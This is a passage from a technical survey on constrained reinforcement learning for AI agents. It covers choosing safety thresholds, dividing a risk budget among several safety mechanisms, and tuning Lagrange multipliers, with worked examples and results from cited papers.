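Several of these papers show that thresholds must be chosen carefully even when the multipliers adjust automatically. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) found that loosening the harm threshold made responses more helpful and less harmless, as expected when a budget binds. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) needed different thresholds for models of different sizes, because a threshold that a large model could meet might leave a small one with no feasible policy. The trained models met every threshold on the training data but fell slightly short on new data, so designers who need a limit to hold in use should train against a somewhat stricter one.

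Overlap between measures affects the thresholds too. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two automatic rewards. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. Raising either reward improved the replies up to a point and then made them worse, as judged by separate automatic measures. The two rewards were correlated, and the best pair of stopping points differed from the points the researchers found by testing each reward alone.

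They then swapped the usual objective and constraint, so the agent stayed as close as possible to the original GPT-2, subject to both rewards reaching their stopping points. This beat a weighted sum of the rewards, even one whose weights were chosen over ten runs, and held up better when training lasted three times as long. Stopping points chosen jointly worked better than those chosen separately, and moving them 10% up or down made the results worse. Separately chosen values fail here because the agent has to reach each target, even one that is too high. It would not have to reach an upper limit that was too high.

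The version closest to an ordinary budget, which maximized the weighted rewards but capped each at its stopping point, performed worse than the versions with targets. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also found a way to choose the thresholds with less computation, by adjusting them within a single run according to the separate quality measures. This worked well with two rewards, but they caution that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

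## Dividing a risk budget among mechanisms

Designers have to choose a limit in nats and a limit on changed files separately, because nobody can convert one into the other. When several mechanisms each limit the chance of a failure, designers can instead set one total, such as a 5% chance that anything goes wrong during a repair, and divide it among the mechanisms.

To divide a risk budget among mechanisms, the designer needs to know the permitted total and express the shares in a common unit. The designer also needs to estimate how much task value each share makes possible, since otherwise there is no reason to prefer one division to another. The overlap between failures also matters, because two mechanisms that guard against the same accident do not need separate allowances for it.

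### Average cost and the chance of failure

A policy can stay within a budget on average loss and still cause rare disasters. Suppose the maintenance agent's owner allows an average loss of ten records per repair. One policy loses exactly ten records every time, and staff can easily re-enter them. Another loses nothing in 999 repairs out of 1,000 and loses 10,000 records in the remaining one. Both policies meet the budget, but only the first would meet a limit that allows at most a one in ten thousand chance of losing 100 or more records in a repair.

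A budget on the average can guarantee the same protection only if it is far tighter. By Markov's inequality, the chance of losing at least 100 records is at most the average loss divided by 100. To guarantee a chance of at most one in ten thousand, the owner would have to limit the average to 0.01 records per repair, which would also rule out the harmless policy. But a probability budget counts the loss of 100 records and the loss of the whole database as the same failure. An owner who cares about the size of the loss can add a second, smaller probability budget for very large losses.

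In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) decide against using Markov decision processes to plan flights for small personal aircraft, partly because a large penalty for crashing does not bound the chance of a crash, and a constrained Markov decision process bounds only expected costs. A designer can still express a probability budget in a constrained process by assigning a cost of 1 the first time a run fails and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The expected cost is then the probability of failure. This requires the agent's state to record whether a failure has already happened.

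### Boole's inequality

Let F<sub>i</sub> be the event that constraint *i* fails, δ<sub>i</sub> its share of the risk, and Δ the permitted total. Boole's inequality says that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances, because the sum counts a run with two failures twice. If the agent keeps each failure within its share, and the shares add up to no more than the total, then

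$$P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n) \;\le\; \sum_i P(F_i) \;\le\; \sum_i \delta_i \;\le\; \Delta$$

This holds whether or not the failures are independent. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, call the separate limits a safe approximation of the joint one, because every plan that meets the separate limits also meets the joint limit. Some plans that meet the joint limit still exceed a separate one. They add that good shares are usually hard to find.

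Separate limits are worth the trouble because they are much easier to compute with. Checking a joint limit exactly means integrating over every uncertain quantity at once, while a separate limit often turns into a simple margin. Suppose a database migration must not run out of disk space, and the agent's forecast of the space it needs has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 10 gigabytes. The agent has to plan to leave free

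$$m(\delta) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A share of 0.1% requires a margin of 31 gigabytes, a share of 1% requires 23, and a share of 5% requires 16. The first 0.9 percentage points of extra risk save about 8 gigabytes, and the next 4 points save only about 7.

### When mechanisms guard against the same failure

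Suppose five mechanisms all guard against losing the customer database, and the designer splits a 5% risk budget equally, giving each 1%. If the mechanisms always fail together, the total risk is 1%, and the agent never uses the other 4%. The designer could instead give each mechanism the full 5%. This keeps the total risk at 5% if the failures coincide, but the total can reach 25% if they never overlap.

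| How the five failures relate | True risk, 1% each | True risk, 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | 1% | 5% |
| They are independent | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| No two ever happen together | 5% | 25% |

Splitting the total budget therefore makes caution compound again. In the earlier repair problem, with a task value of 20x − x², suppose each unit of effort adds half a percentage point to the chance of losing the database. One mechanism with the whole 5% budget lets the agent reach x = 10, for a value of 100. Two mechanisms with 2.5% each stop it at x = 5, for a value of 75. Five mechanisms with 1% each stop it at x = 2, for a value of 36, although the danger is the same and every mechanism estimates it correctly.

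Ono and colleagues calculate the waste for N constraints. It is zero if no two failures can occur together, and (N − 1)/N of the total if the failures always occur together. If the failures are independent, the waste is of the order of the square of the total, which is tiny when the total is small. They argue that most practical problems are closer to the zero-waste case, since an aircraft that hits one obstacle does not usually hit another. That is reasonable for obstacles in different places, but not for cautious mechanisms, which designers often add precisely because they want a second check on the same danger.

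The designer can sort the mechanisms by the accident they guard against. If three of the five guard against data loss and two against a service outage, the designer can give 2.5% to each accident and let each mechanism use the full 2.5%. The total risk stays within 5% if the sorting is right, but it could reach 12.5% if all five failures turn out to be distinct.

A designer who can estimate the overlaps can do better than sorting. Put the mechanisms in any order and subtract from each one's risk the part that it shares with the mechanism before it:

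$$P(F_1\cup\dots\cup F_n) \;\le\; P(F_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n}\big[P(F_i) - P(F_i \cap F_{i-1})\big]$$

This holds because every run with a failure has an earliest mechanism in the order that failed. The mechanism before it, if there is one, did not fail, so the right-hand side counts that run at least once. If 80% of each mechanism's failures coincide with failures of the one before, five mechanisms with a share of δ each have a combined failure probability of at most 1.8δ. Each share can then be almost 2.8% instead of 1%.

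The guarantee holds only if the estimated overlap is no larger than the real one. The real overlap also depends on the policy, so the designer has to estimate it again after retraining, because mechanisms that agreed about the old agent's mistakes may disagree about the new agent's.

Simulation can also check the total risk directly, by counting the runs in which anything failed. About 60 runs without a failure support a 5% limit with 95% confidence, but a limit of one in ten thousand requires about 30,000. Where failures are frequent enough to count, a designer can use one observed failure rate for all the mechanisms together instead of dividing the total among them.

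### Equal marginal value

After dealing with overlap, the designer should assign the remaining shares where they add the most value. Suppose database repairs and website repairs share a risk budget of 8 units. The database work is worth 20x − x² with x units, and the website work is worth 10y − y² with y units.

An equal split gives 64 + 24 = 88. At that point, a little more risk is worth 12 per unit to the database work and only 2 per unit to the website work, so the designer should move some across. The gain runs out when the two rates are equal:

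$$20 - 2x = 10 - 2y, \qquad x + y = 8$$

The solution is x = 6.5 and y = 1.5, for a total value of 87.75 + 12.75 = 100.5. If the designer enforces 6.5 and 1.5 as separate budgets, both have a multiplier of 7. With the equal split, the multipliers were 12 for x and 2 for y, so moving some of the budget from y to x raised the total value.

The best division may give some uses nothing. If the total were only 4 units, the database work should get all of it, because even at x = 4 it gains 12 per unit, and the website work never gains more than 10 per unit.

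When one optimizer plans both kinds of repair, it finds this division from the single constraint x + y ≤ 8. An explicit division matters when separate teams or agents do the planning. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* (Williams and Ono, 2009) proposes a market-based method for such cases. In economics, tâtonnement means adjusting a price until demand equals supply. In the example, if a coordinator sets a price of 5 per unit of risk, the requests are 7.5 and 2.5 units, which is more than the budget of 8. At a price of 8, the requests are 6 and 1, which leaves one unit unused. At a price of 7, they are 6.5 and 1.5, which add up to 8.

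The coordinator doesn't need to know how either team values its work, but the teams have to ask for what they really need. If the website team exaggerated the value of its work as 20y − y² when making its requests, each team would get 4 units and the true total would fall back to 88.

The rule of equal marginal value applies only to quantities that people are willing to trade for one another. A multiplier on divergence is in task value per nat, and a multiplier on data loss is in task value per percentage point of risk, so it has no significance if the two numbers are equal. Measuring divergence in bits instead of nats would lower its multiplier by about 31% without changing the agent.

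A shared unit isn't enough either, because a 1% chance of leaking customer data is much worse than a 1% chance of losing a draft. Ono and colleagues set separate risk totals for failures that differ in this way. In their example of a sightseeing flight, the passengers accept a 1% chance of failing to visit the scenic area or reach the destination as planned, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The planner divides each total among the constraints it covers and never moves risk from one total to the other. The maintenance agent's owner could likewise set one total for failures that staff can repair in an afternoon and a much smaller one for failures that nobody can repair.

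### Iterative risk allocation

A designer usually can't write a simple formula for the value of each share, but can still find out which shares a plan leaves unused. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) turned this into an algorithm for controlling machines under random disturbances.

Ono and colleagues explain the idea with a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Keeping the same distance from the wall everywhere wastes risk on the straights, where going closer saves no time. A good driver leaves a wide margin there and cuts close at the corner. Ayton and Levine (2016), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a set of course notes with the same title as the original paper, describe how the algorithm finds such a division:

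1. Divide the total equally among all the constraints.
2. Turn each share into a safety margin and find the best plan that respects the margins.
3. Compute the risk that this plan takes at each constraint. A constraint is active if the plan uses its whole share, up to a small tolerance, and inactive otherwise.
4. Lower the share of every inactive constraint part of the way towards the risk the plan actually takes there.
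5. Divide the risk this frees equally among the active constraints.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the plan stops improving. Stop early if every constraint is active or none is.

Suppose a repair has five stages, each allowed a 1% risk. The best plan uses the full 1% at the first two stages and 0.2%, 0.1% and 0% at the others. If the algorithm lowers the last three shares halfway to the risk used, they fall to 0.6%, 0.55% and 0.5%, which frees 1.35 percentage points. Splitting these equally between the first two stages raises their shares to 1.675% each, and the total is still 5%.

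The plan can't get worse from one round to the next. After step 4, the current plan still fits the limits and is still the best, because no share has dropped below the risk the plan takes. Step 5 only loosens limits, so the current plan remains available.

However, the algorithm can stop too early. In the example with 8 units, both uses would benefit from more than an equal split gives them, so both constraints are active. The algorithm would stop at once with a value of 88, although another division gives 100.5. Ono and Williams acknowledge that a division may not be optimal even when every constraint is active, and that their method is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. A designer can check for this by comparing the multipliers when the algorithm stops, then move risk to the constraint with the highest one.

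The algorithm also doesn't recover risk budget that goes unused because mechanisms overlap. If five mechanisms monitor the same accident and each uses its full 1%, all five are active, so the algorithm reallocates nothing. The true risk stays at 1%, even though the allocations add up to 5%.

Ono and Williams tested the method on 237 randomly generated control problems, each with ten time steps, two limits on position and a total risk budget of 5%. The aim was to minimize control effort. An older method based on a very cautious bound needed an average effort of 0.350 and had a true failure rate below 0.001%. Iterative allocation needed 0.091, about a quarter as much, and failed 3.78% of the time. A more exact search over divisions of the budget took about 80 to 90 times as long and, after 300 rounds, still had slightly worse results on average. Extreme caution can therefore require much more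 control effort, but the published comparison does not include an equal split of the budget, so it does not show how much the reallocation itself contributed.

Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020) do make that comparison in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*. They simulated a spacecraft that approaches another and must stay inside its partner's line of sight, with a total risk of 3% over 15 steps. Covariance steering means controlling the spread of possible final positions and speeds as well as their average. They required the final spread to stay within a set limit.

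| | Equal split | Iterative allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted total risk | 3% | 3% |
| True risk | 1.23% | 2.998% |
| Measure of final spread | 0.5546 | 0.6279 |

With an equal split, the spacecraft used only 41% of its allowed risk, mostly because it flew close to two of the region's boundaries and far from the others. Iterative allocation used nearly all of it, with a risk of 2.998%. That figure may be the sum of the separate risks, because it looks a little high for the chance of at least one failure. Even independent failures spread over many steps, with risks adding up to 3%, would give about 2.96%. The difference would hardly affect the comparison, since an equal split would still have left more than half of the allowance unused.

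The final spread was larger because the controller no longer reduced the uncertainty further than the task required. This is not a benefit in itself, and the objective, which combined control effort with distance from the target, fell only slightly. Geng and Xie call a solution conservative if its chance of violation is far below the permitted level or its objective value is far above the minimum. The equal split was clearly conservative by the first test but hardly at all by the second. A designer who finds that an agent leaves most of its risk budget unused should therefore check how much task value a better division would add before developing one.

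### Budgeted decision processes

Iterative allocation evaluates shares one plan at a time. Boutilier and Lu, in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2016), instead compute the value of every possible budget in advance. They studied advertising, where a company divides one budget among many customers who respond separately. An ordinary constrained Markov decision process has a fixed budget, but their *budgeted* process adds the available budget b to the state s, so its solution gives a value V(s, b) for every combination of state and budget.

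With t steps left, the agent chooses an action *a* and a budget b′ for each state s′ it might reach next:

$$V_t(s,b) = \max_{a,\,b'} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\,|\,s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s', b'_{s'}) \Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\,|\,s,a)\, b'_{s'} \le b$$

Here r is the reward of the action, c its cost, γ the discount factor and P(s′ | s, a) the probability of reaching s′. The agent can commit more than the remaining budget to a promising customer and less to an unpromising one, as long as the average stays within that budget.

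They prove that the value is a concave function of the budget, meaning that each extra unit adds no more than the one before. This holds even when each action must be taken whole or not at all, because the agent may randomize. Suppose the only useful action uses 4 units of the budget and is worth 12. With a budget of 2, an agent that cannot randomize gets nothing, while one that takes the action half the time gets 6 and uses 2 units on average.

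Concavity makes the division easy. A greedy algorithm lists every possible increase in every customer's budget, sorts the increases by value gained per unit, and funds them in that order until the money runs out. In the example of the database and website repairs, with steps of one unit, successive units of database work are worth 19, 17, 15, 13, 11, 9, 7 and so on, and units of website work are worth 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The eight most valuable units total 100, half a point below the exact optimum. Without concavity, the greedy algorithm could miss a use that gains nothing from its first few units but a great deal from the next.

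Boutilier and Lu compared greedy and equal division for 1,000 simulated customers spread over 12 stages of interest in a product:

| Total budget | Value, equal split | Value, greedy division | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36,997 | 39,819 | 7.6% |
| 2,000 | 40,312 | 44,560 | 10.5% |
| 5,000 | 47,142 | 53,178 | 12.8% |
| 10,000 | 53,774 | 58,357 | 8.5% |

In a much larger model built from a real advertiser's records, the gain was about 6%. These improvements are useful but modest, and they come from a setting where customers differ. When every customer starts in the same state, the greedy method divides the budget equally.

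Because the budget limits only the average, actual spending varied a lot. In one run with 10 units per customer, about a third of the customers cost more than their allocation, and most of those cost at least 50% more. Over 30 simulations, the company exceeded its total budget 13 times, once by 11.7%. Holding each customer strictly to the allocation was a poor remedy because it cut the total value to between roughly a third and a half of what it had been.

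The algorithm worked better when it redivided the remaining money after every step according to the customers' new states. In 100 trials it never exceeded the total budget, and the value stayed about the same or rose slightly. In the larger model it also prevented overspending but reduced the value by 10% to 12%.

### Reassigning risk while the agent works

Unspent money is still there after each step, but risk is different. Suppose the maintenance agent plans to take a 3% risk in the first half of a repair and 2% in the second, and the first half goes well. It would be wrong to say that the agent has used no risk and can take the full 5% in the second half. An agent that followed this rule would have a total risk, judged from the start, of

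$$0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.05 = 7.85\%$$

The agent took the 3% risk even though nothing happened, so in the second half it can take the remaining 2% divided by the 97% chance of getting that far, or about 2.06%. It can reassign more only if it turned out not to need a risky step, for example because the table it had planned to rebuild was intact. The budgeted process calculates this correctly if the cost is the chance of failing at each step, because it weights every later budget by the chance of reaching that point.

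Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, divide risk again each time a vehicle replans. They point out that a fixed division gives a forbidden region the same share whether the vehicle is beside it or far away. In their simulations, the vehicle looks ten steps ahead and divides a total risk of 15% among those steps. It also chooses one of 125 ready-made rules for correcting its course after a disturbance. Their method chooses the division and the rule at the same time. Earlier methods alternated between the two, which they say doesn't guarantee reaching even a locally best combination.

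They made this fast enough to be practical by replacing the normal distribution's awkward inverse with a slightly cautious approximation. With an obstacle present, their quickest version took 0.35 seconds per decision on average, against 224 seconds for trying every correction rule in turn. They did not test a fixed division, so the simulations show that online allocation is feasible but not how much it improves on a fixed one.

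The 15% covers only the next ten steps, and the vehicle gets a new 15% each time it replans, so it does not limit the risk of a whole journey. A designer who wants such a limit has to subtract the risk already taken, as in the calculation above.

Their objective also penalizes the vehicle for the risk it allocates, in addition to the limit on total risk. When they made this penalty ten times larger, the vehicle took longer, more cautious paths around the obstacle, even though the limit had not changed. This is the same combination of budget and penalty described earlier for impact. If the penalty is large, the budget can have hardly any effect.

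Better allocation also depends more on the risk estimates. Suppose two stages of a repair share a 5% risk budget, and the agent underestimates the risk of one of them by a factor of three. With an equal split, the true total can reach 7.5% + 2.5% = 10%. But an optimizer might give the underestimated stage 4% because it appears to offer more benefit for its risk, and the true total could then reach 12% + 1% = 13%. The designer can cap the share of any poorly understood stage or use a pessimistic estimate of its risk.

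## Enforcing several budgets with Lagrange multipliers

Once the designer has set the budgets, a training algorithm has to find a policy that keeps within all of them. This would be ordinary training if the designer knew the right multipliers, but they depend on the task and on the other budgets. The usual method starts every multiplier at zero and corrects it as training goes on:

1. Improve the policy on the task reward minus each cost measure times its current multiplier.
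2. Run the policy and measure each cost.
3. Raise a multiplier if the policy exceeded that budget. Lower it towards zero if the policy left slack.
4. Repeat from step 1 until the costs and multipliers settle.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(C_i(\pi) - d_i)\big)$$

where η is the step size, which sets how strongly each multiplier reacts.

The earlier repair problem, with task value 20x − x² and a budget of 7, can be worked through by hand. When the multipliers add up to Λ, the agent's best effort is 10 − Λ/2. With a step size of 1, the agent starts at an effort of 10, which is 3 over budget, so the multiplier rises to 3. Effort then falls to 8.5, which is 1.5 over budget, so the multiplier rises to 4.5, and then to 5.25 in the next round. Each round halves the multiplier's remaining distance to 6, where effort is 7.

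The agent begins by exceeding all three budgets of 7, 8 and 9, so their multipliers are 3, 2 and 1 after the first round. It soon falls below the budgets of 8 and 9, and after five rounds their multipliers are back at zero, while the multiplier on the budget of 7 has reached 5 and is rising toward 6.

### Copies of a budget and the step size

Three identical budgets of 7 lead to the same effort as one, but training reaches it differently. Each budget has its own multiplier, and each round adjusts all three for the same excess, so their sum changes three times as much as a single multiplier would.

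| Round | One budget: Λ | Effort | Three copies: Λ | Effort | Four copies: Λ | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 8.5 | 9 | 5.5 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 7.75 | 4.5 | 7.75 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 7.38 | 6.75 | 6.63 | 12 | 4 |
| Eventually | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 0 or 12 | 10 or 4 |

With three copies, the sum overshoots to 9, comes back to 4.5 and settles at 6. With four, it swings between 0 and 12 for ever. For *n* copies, as long as no multiplier hits zero, each round multiplies the distance from 6 by

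$$1 - \frac{n\eta}{2}$$

The run converges only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the step size must be below 4/n. Dividing the original step size by the number of copies reproduces the first run exactly.

The swing can bring back the excessive caution that budgets should prevent. If training with four copies stops in the wrong round, the designer gets a policy with an effort of 4 and a value of 64, the same as under two summed penalties of 6. Averaged over the whole run, effort is 7, which meets the budget, but value is 82 instead of 91. With five copies, effort alternates between 10 and 2.5, and even the average falls below the budget.

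Partial overlap also reduces the safe step size. In the earlier example with separate database and code work, any step size below 4 works with a budget on database changes alone, and any below 2 works with a budget on all changes alone. With both budgets, convergence is guaranteed only below about 1.5.

The unit of measurement matters more than the number of copies. If the designer measured effort in tenths, the budget would be 70, each excess would be ten times as large, and each point on the multiplier would deter ten times as much effort. The same step size would change the agent's effort by a hundred times as much. Dividing every cost by its budget before computing the excess removes this dependence on units.

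### Damping the swings

In the run by hand, the agent adopts its best effort for the current multipliers immediately. A real agent learns gradually, so the multipliers can keep rising after they are already high enough. Suppose effort changes at the rate 20 − 2x − Λ, the slope of the penalized objective, while Λ changes at the rate K<sub>I</sub>(x − 7). Combining the two gives

$$\ddot{x} + 2\dot{x} + K_I\,(x - 7) = 0$$

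which also describes a weight on a spring with friction. With one budget and K<sub>I</sub> = 1, effort falls from 10 to 7 without going below it. Four copies make K<sub>I</sub> = 4, a stiffer spring, and effort dips to about 6.5 before it recovers.

Control engineers have long dealt with such swings in thermostats and autopilots. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, treat the multiplier as the setting of a controller and the safety of the policy as its reading. An ordinary multiplier is then integral control, because it adds up past violations. A penalty that grows with the current violation is proportional control. They use both:

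$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P \times \text{current violation} + K_I \times \text{sum of past violations}\big)$$

In the spring equation, the proportional term raises the friction from 2 to 2 + K<sub>P</sub>. With four copies, K<sub>P</sub> = 2 is enough to remove the dip. Proportional control alone would not be enough, because the penalty stays up only while the violation lasts. With K<sub>P</sub> = 2 and no integral term, effort would settle at 8.5.

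A third term, the derivative, raises the multiplier when a cost is increasing, even if the cost is still within budget. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) credits this proportional-integral-derivative (PID) version to Stooke and colleagues (2020). Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that their multiplier still oscillated with the PID version, so they replaced the sum of past violations with a weighted average that favours recent ones.

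The large violations of early training drop out of that average, but using it reintroduces the weakness of proportional control. When the agent stays exactly on its budget, the average falls to zero, and so does the multiplier. With a combined gain of 10 on the current and average violations, effort in the repair problem would settle at 7.5. Zhang and colleagues also made their agent choose the lowest-cost action from a sample and trained it to overestimate the cost of its own choices. The agent earned more reward and broke the cost limit less often during training than the methods they compared it with, but both extra forms of caution could have contributed to the lower cost.

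#### Multipliers that rise quickly and fall slowly

A very strict safety target can leave an agent overcautious for a long time. Suppose the target is 99.9% safety and an early policy is safe only half the time. One round with that policy adds 0.499 to the sum of past violations. A perfectly safe policy exceeds the target by only 0.001, so it takes 499 rounds to undo that one round, and meanwhile the agent trains under a multiplier that is far too high.

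Peng and colleagues slow or stop the sum's growth while the violation is large. They trained a simulated car to follow another closely without coming within two metres. The sum did not grow when safety was more than 20 percentage points below target, grew at 30% of the normal rate when it was 5 to 20 points below, and grew normally when the shortfall was under 5 points. When training started from unsafe policies with a 99.9% safety target, the version without this rule quickly became completely safe but then kept driving too cautiously and earned poor reward, a problem the rule fixed.

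They also compared the full method with its parts, at targets of 90% and 99.9%. Proportional control missed both targets at both gains they tried. The ordinary multiplier roughly met both targets, but oscillated at 90% and earned less reward than the full method.

#### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian builds the next correction into the objective, so the agent takes it into account while choosing its policy. For each budget, it replaces the usual charge with a curve that gets steeper as the cost rises:

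$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\rho}\sum_i \Big[\max\big(0,\, \lambda_i + \rho\,(C_i(\pi) - d_i)\big)^2 - \lambda_i^2\Big]$$

The number ρ sets how steep the curve is and is also the step size for the multipliers. In the repair problem with four copies and ρ = 1, the summed multiplier goes through 0, 4, 5.33 and 5.78 as it converges to 6, while effort goes through 8, 7.33 and 7.11 as it converges to 7. Each round multiplies the summed multiplier's distance from 6 by 2/(2 + nρ), which is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the number of copies n grows, so extra copies speed up convergence without causing oscillation.

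This method also works in some problems where no fixed weights do. In the earlier problem of minimizing cos *x* with sin *x* at most 0.6, using the correct multiplier as a weight put the solution at the top of an arch. Adding the curve with ρ = 7 makes the solution the lowest point of the whole interval.

However, the agent has to optimize a steeper objective, and a large ρ magnifies errors in the measured costs. When the agent improves by small steps, each step weights cost *i* by λ<sub>i</sub> + ρ(C<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>i</sub>), or by zero if that is negative. This is the proportional-integral rule again, so the two repairs are closely related.

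#### Normalized and bounded multipliers

A very large multiplier λ makes every policy update large, which can destabilize training. Peng and colleagues therefore divide the update by 1 + λ. The task reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. The division changes the size of the update but not the balance between reward and cost.

Designers can also put a ceiling on each multiplier. This limits overshoot, but the agent may then never meet a budget that needs a higher multiplier. With a ceiling of 4 in the repair problem, effort would settle at 8. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* accepts this risk for language model agents with spending limits. Success earns 1 point, and the ceiling ensures that an agent never scores less for succeeding over budget than for failing within it. The paper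 therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will meet its target of overspending in at most 5% of runs.

### When the policy needs the multipliers as input

As the two-state example in the introduction showed, fixed multipliers may not single out the right policy, even when their values are right. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same problem with an agent that monitors three regions. From the middle region it has to move left or right, and from either side it can stay or return to the middle. It must spend at least a third of its time on each side, and as much time as possible in the middle. The agent can achieve this by flipping a coin at every step to choose its move, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each region.

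Suppose a step in the middle earns 1, and a step on either side earns that side's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the middle whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the sides. If the left multiplier is above 1 and higher than the right one, the agent stays on the left permanently. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. The ordinary method therefore keeps switching between bad policies, whatever step size the designer chooses.

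Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. They train one policy across a range of multiplier values, which it takes as input, and keep updating the multipliers while the agent works. Each multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. When the agent has neglected the left side for long enough, the left multiplier passes 1 and the agent goes there. In their test, the agent updated the multipliers every ten steps. It spent a third of the whole run on the left, as required, although the proportions were never right within a single stretch.

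They prove that, under standard assumptions, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size and B is the largest gap between a single step's reward and its requirement. In the example, B is 2/3 and η is 0.5, so the average reward could be up to 0.11 below the best value of 0.33. A smaller step size reduces this maximum loss but makes the agent slower to correct a shortfall. In a larger test, four regions required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements.

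Ordinary training can produce the same alternation, but the agent has to relearn its policy each time the multipliers cross a threshold. In one such run, the policy took about 8,000 rounds to change after the multiplier passed 1, and the shortfall kept growing in the meantime. Alternatively, saving every policy from training and picking one at random for each stretch of work gives the same long-run averages, but this is impractical for large models.

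This method could control the maintenance agent's average disruption per week. After a disruptive week, the multiplier would be high and the agent would hold back. After several quiet weeks, the multiplier would be at zero. Because it can't go lower, the agent couldn't build up an unlimited allowance for disruption later. The method doesn't suit a budget on unrecoverable data loss, since later caution can't make up for a lost database.

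### How closely trained agents keep to their budgets

A multiplier method aims for the limit itself, so small misses on either side are normal. Peng and colleagues tried 13 settings of their controller with a 90% safety target. Average safety ranged from 88.2% to 91.6%, and six settings fell slightly short.

Other results are much worse. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to balance a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart, and hover a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The agents also chose how long to wait between actions, and earned a bonus for waiting longer. Before each action, a program predicted whether the system would tilt too far by the next one. One set of agents had a multiplier and a budget that allowed predictions of excessive tilt on 1% of steps.

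| System | Budget | Predicted violations, best saved policy | Predicted violations, final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1% | 6.21% | 41.95% |
| Cart and pole | 1% | 0.48% | 19.00% |
| Quadrotor | 1% | 35.45% | 65.65% |

These are averages over three training runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points for the final pendulum figure. This may be partly because the multiplier rose slowly. Its step size was 0.01, so even with violations on 35% of steps, each update raised it by only 0.0034, while the bonus for waiting could reach 16 points per step.

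Another set of agents had a hard override. When the program predicted too much tilt, it replaced the agent's action with one from a simple backup controller and scheduled the next decision as soon as possible. Haroon and colleagues report no actual violations for these agents. They say this is true by construction, but their proof shows only that, near the balance point, the backup controller doesn't increase an energy-like measure of instability, which still allows a single tilt angle to grow briefly.

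The override also made the agents less timid. Their best policies waited longer between actions than the best policies with a multiplier: 0.385 seconds against 0.304 for the pendulum, 0.308 against 0.149 for the cart, and 0.281 against 0.188 for the quadrotor. The override intervened on fewer than 2% of steps. Haroon and colleagues explain that an agent with only a penalty hedges by acting more often, whereas the override lets it commit to long waits.

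The multiplier's poor results depend at least partly on the learning algorithm. In a harder test with a quadrotor in three dimensions, Haroon and colleagues used a different algorithm, and the agent with a multiplier also had no violations. It waited 0.31 seconds between actions, slightly longer than the agent with the override.

#### Twenty-three budgets at once

Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, tested 23 budgets together in a simulated mobile network with three base stations and 20 users. Each station could be on for at most 60% of 10,000 time slots, and each user could switch stations in at most 1.5% of them. In the Lagrangian version, each budget had its own multiplier, which the algorithm updated after every training episode.

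The Lyapunov version updated its prices in every time slot instead. It kept a virtual queue for each budget, a running total of use beyond the allowance so far:

$$Z \leftarrow \max(0,\; Z + \text{use in this slot} - \text{allowance per slot})$$

This is the multiplier rule with a step size of 1, applied within an episode instead of between episodes. The multiplier starts at zero, rises while a station uses energy too fast, and falls when the station is idle.

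Neither version kept within every budget without a final check that blocked any action over budget. When Jeong and colleagues removed this check, at least 96% of runs under every learned method broke at least one budget. There were 23 budgets, so even if each failed independently in only 13% of runs, about 96% of runs would break at least one. Their theorem for multipliers doesn't rule this out, because it bounds only the average violation over all training episodes, and halving that bound takes four times as much training.

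With the final check in place, the multiplier methods left energy unused, keeping stations on 51% to 56% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for the queue methods. Most of the multiplier methods also needed 70 training episodes, while the queue methods needed ten. But the queues responded too late when budgets were tight. When Jeong and colleagues cut the energy allowance from 60% to 50%, one queue method used up its energy early and left the network with no active station in 17% of time slots, compared with 7% for the corresponding multiplier method. Multiplying the queue method's energy penalty by eight reduced its share of slots with no active station to 8%.

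A multiplier suits short jobs because its learned weight applies from the first step. For long jobs in which the agent has to spread out its use of a budget, a queue is suitable as long as its weight rises early enough to change the agent's behavior.

#### Budgets stated at test time

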